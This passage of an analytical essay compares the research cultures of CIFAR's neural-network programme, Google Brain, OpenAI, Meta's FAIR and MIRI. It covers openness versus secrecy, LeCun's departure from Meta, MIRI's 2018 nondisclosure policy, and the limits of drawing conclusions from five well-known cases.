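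FAIR's most widely used product is probably PyTorch, free software for building neural networks. Google had hoped that its own free software, TensorFlow, would help keep the company ahead, but Lee writes that PyTorch easily overtook TensorFlow. OpenAI, which was disclosing less and less of its own work, made PyTorch its standard tool in 2020. FAIR researchers also built the first Llama model, and two of them left to co-found Mistral AI. When outsiders improved Meta's software, both Meta and its competitors benefited.

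From 2023 Meta gave the development of later Llama models to a separate product group. In 2025 FAIR lost more of its standing:

- In April Pineau announced that she was stepping down.
- In June Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data-labelling company Scale AI and brought in its 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new superintelligence division, as Fortune (2025) reported. LeCun, who had reported to Meta's chief product officer, now reported to Wang.
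- In October Meta cut 600 AI jobs. Storyboard18 reports that the cuts fell disproportionately on FAIR, and SiliconANGLE (2025) that they included some of its senior directors.

LeCun confirmed in November that he would leave at the end of the year. In his announcement, covered in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup*, he called FAIR's impact "spectacular" and said he was founding a company to continue his research on machines that understand the physical world. Meta would be a partner, he said, but many uses of the research lay outside its business. He was blunter in a January 2026 *Financial Times* interview, saying that Wang had no experience of research or of what attracts and repels researchers, and that nobody tells a researcher like him what to do.

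These reasons have more to do with the choice of project than with the freedom to publish. eWeek's *Meta's Chief AI Scientist to Exit and Launch Startup* also links LeCun's exit to Mark Zuckerberg's turn from open-ended research to rapid commercialisation. LeCun had long argued that language models would never lead to human-level intelligence, while Meta was spending billions on them. Its Llama 4 models had disappointed many users that April. A secretive lab might have lost influence just as quickly if its best-known scientist had shared LeCun's doubts.

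LeCun's new company, AMI, promises "open publications and open source". Its founders also say they share a belief that "real intelligence does not start in language". Like CIFAR's programme, AMI combines openness with commitment to a technical idea that most of the industry doubts. At least two of its other founders, Mike Rabbat and Pascale Fung, came from FAIR, so part of that lab's culture has moved with its people. But openness is easy for a young company to promise. OpenAI made a similar promise in 2015 and disclosed less once it had something that competitors wanted to copy.

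### MIRI's withheld results

MIRI is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that aims to prevent advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. It decided to keep most of its research secret even though, unlike the frontier labs, it had no product to protect. MIRI (2018) explained the rule in a post under the name of Nate Soares, then its executive director. Results would stay inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected the release to improve safety.

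Soares's main reason was that nobody can tell early on what an insight will lead to. He gave two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic puts limits on a computer's rounding errors but doesn't make calculations faster, so publishing a safety idea like that would be harmless. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph, but it helped researchers invent the systems that can, so a safety idea like that could speed up the development of dangerous AI.

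He also argued that secrecy gave researchers more freedom. Some had noticed themselves avoiding lines of thought that might be dangerous to publish. They reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone agreed to keep the discussion private. This argument is unusual because most studies of publication treat secrecy as something scientists dislike. However, MIRI measured only how the researchers felt, not what they later discovered.

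Soares compared MIRI's unfinished ideas to the physicist Michael Faraday's notes, which were of little use to others until James Clerk Maxwell turned them into equations. The comparison supports his case less than it seems to, because Faraday published his experiments in detail and Maxwell learned from them. Maxwell would have had much less to work with if Faraday had kept them to himself.

MIRI expected the policy to reduce feedback from outsiders and make it harder to attract and assess recruits, since working together on open problems is a good way to find out who fits. Donors would also have less to judge MIRI by. Soares expected these drawbacks to be "substantial" and planned to work hard only on the recruiting problem. MIRI's efforts included hiring more programmers and running workshops where promising computer scientists could discuss AI risk. It also no longer needed recruits to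 share its research tastes quite so closely.

MIRI had aimed to hire ten researchers over 2018 and 2019, and had hired two when it appealed for donations. When it reviewed 2018, it had hired three and thought it would most likely reach six to eight by the end of 2019 (MIRI, 2019). The policy was too recent to explain much of this shortfall. The fears about donors also seem to have been exaggerated, because in 2020 MIRI received its largest grant yet, $7.7 million over two years from the foundation Open Philanthropy.

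In 2018, Soares wrote that MIRI's strength lay in research, not outreach. But in December 2020 MIRI reported limited progress on the secret projects it had been most excited about, and its leaders began looking for better approaches. In 2024 it announced that it would prioritize public communication and policy over technical research, which it thought very unlikely to succeed in time.

Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, wrote in 2021 that managers had told researchers not to ask one another about their projects, in case the question forced someone to reveal that theirs was secret. She said an executive was supposed to put people with similar interests in touch. If that was typical, staff lost the chance conversations that helped Google's researchers write the transformer paper. But Taylor left before the 2018 announcement, so her account may not describe how the later policy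 worked.

Buck Shlegeris, who helped MIRI recruit in 2018, later co-founded Redwood Research, a safety lab that publishes its work. Evan Hubinger moved from MIRI to Anthropic. As an intern at MIRI, he had begun a paper on how a trained model could end up pursuing its own goals. MIRI chose to release the paper, which appeared in 2019 and became one of the most influential in AI safety and MIRI's best-known research from those years.

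Hardly anyone outside MIRI has seen the secret work, so this doesn't prove that it was worse. Its methods may have been poor, or good methods may have suffered from too little criticism. The problem may also have been too hard for a small team under any publication rule. A company's secret research eventually produces models that outsiders can test, but MIRI released no product and kept most of its results private.

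### Comparing the five groups

| | CIFAR programme | Google Brain | OpenAI from 2018 | Meta's FAIR | MIRI from 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Normal academic publication | Published freely | Disclosed less with each model | Published papers and released software | Withheld most results |
| Shared commitment | Neural networks | Little beyond freedom for researchers | Larger models, and AI that benefits everyone | Open research | Preventing an AI catastrophe |
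| Who came | Academics with an unfashionable interest | Academics and people from other sciences | Researchers and engineers who expected scale to work | Academics who wanted to keep publishing | Mathematicians and programmers worried about AI |
| What it produced | Methods and trained researchers | The transformer and TensorFlow | The GPT models | PyTorch and the first Llama | A few public papers and much unseen work |
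| Where leavers went | Google, Facebook, Apple | Start-ups, OpenAI | Anthropic and other labs | Mistral AI, AMI | Redwood Research, Anthropic |
| Rival explanation | Faster chips and more data | Google's wealth and a young field | Microsoft's money and a lucky bet | Meta's wealth, then its failures with language models | A problem too hard for a small team |

In three of these histories, other organisations profited from a freer group's work. Google and Facebook hired CIFAR's members, OpenAI built on Google's transformer, and many labs adopted PyTorch. Free groups seem to be good at starting things that their sponsors don't finish, as Aghion and colleagues' model implies. But new ideas also come from less free groups. Lee describes DeepMind as a top-down organisation, and it produced AlphaFold2, for which two of its researchers won a Nobel Prize.

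OpenAI's history suggests that a lab must concentrate its effort to turn an idea into a large system, and that a shared belief makes this easier. MIRI also concentrated on a few approaches that its leaders believed in, but had little success. One difference is that OpenAI could see each year whether a larger model worked better, while MIRI had to judge its progress mostly by argument. A strongly committed group probably needs some test whose results its own members can't explain away. Publication or a product can provide one. A group with neither could show its results in confidence to a few critics who don't share its beliefs. Soares mentioned showing selected findings to other groups, but he had in mind groups that shared MIRI's concern with security and the common good.

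Five cases can't establish any of this, because most of them are well known for having succeeded. Nobody has compiled a list of the groups from the early 2000s that persisted with methods that never worked. Suppose that 100 groups commit themselves to an unfashionable method and 2 succeed, while 100 others spread their efforts and 4 succeed. A historian who studied only the successes would find two stories about commitment paying off, even though commitment halved a group's chance of success.

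Four of the five histories also follow one circle of people working on neural networks. Sutskever studied under Hinton, worked at Brain and then led OpenAI's research. LeCun belonged to CIFAR's programme and founded FAIR. The four cases provide much less evidence than four unrelated groups would, because all of them would have looked misguided if the technology had failed.

Progress in the field could also have shaped the labs' cultures, rather than the reverse. In Aghion and colleagues' model, freedom gives way to direction as research gets closer to a product, and neural networks were far from a product in 2004 and close to one by 2020. Sponsors adapting to this change would have produced the same sequence of open groups followed by concentrated, secretive ones, even if culture had no effect on what anyone discovered.

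Google's merger of Brain and DeepMind in April 2023 could provide a better test. Lee expected Brain's bottom-up culture to clash with DeepMind's top-down one. Both groups kept the same parent company and faced the same pressure to catch up with ChatGPT, but management should have changed more for Brain's researchers. If the variety of their work fell more after the merger than that of DeepMind's researchers, the loss of freedom would be a plausible cause. The comparison would have to include unpublished projects, because the merged lab also tightened its publication rules. It would also have to include people like Lee, whom Google laid off three months before the merger.
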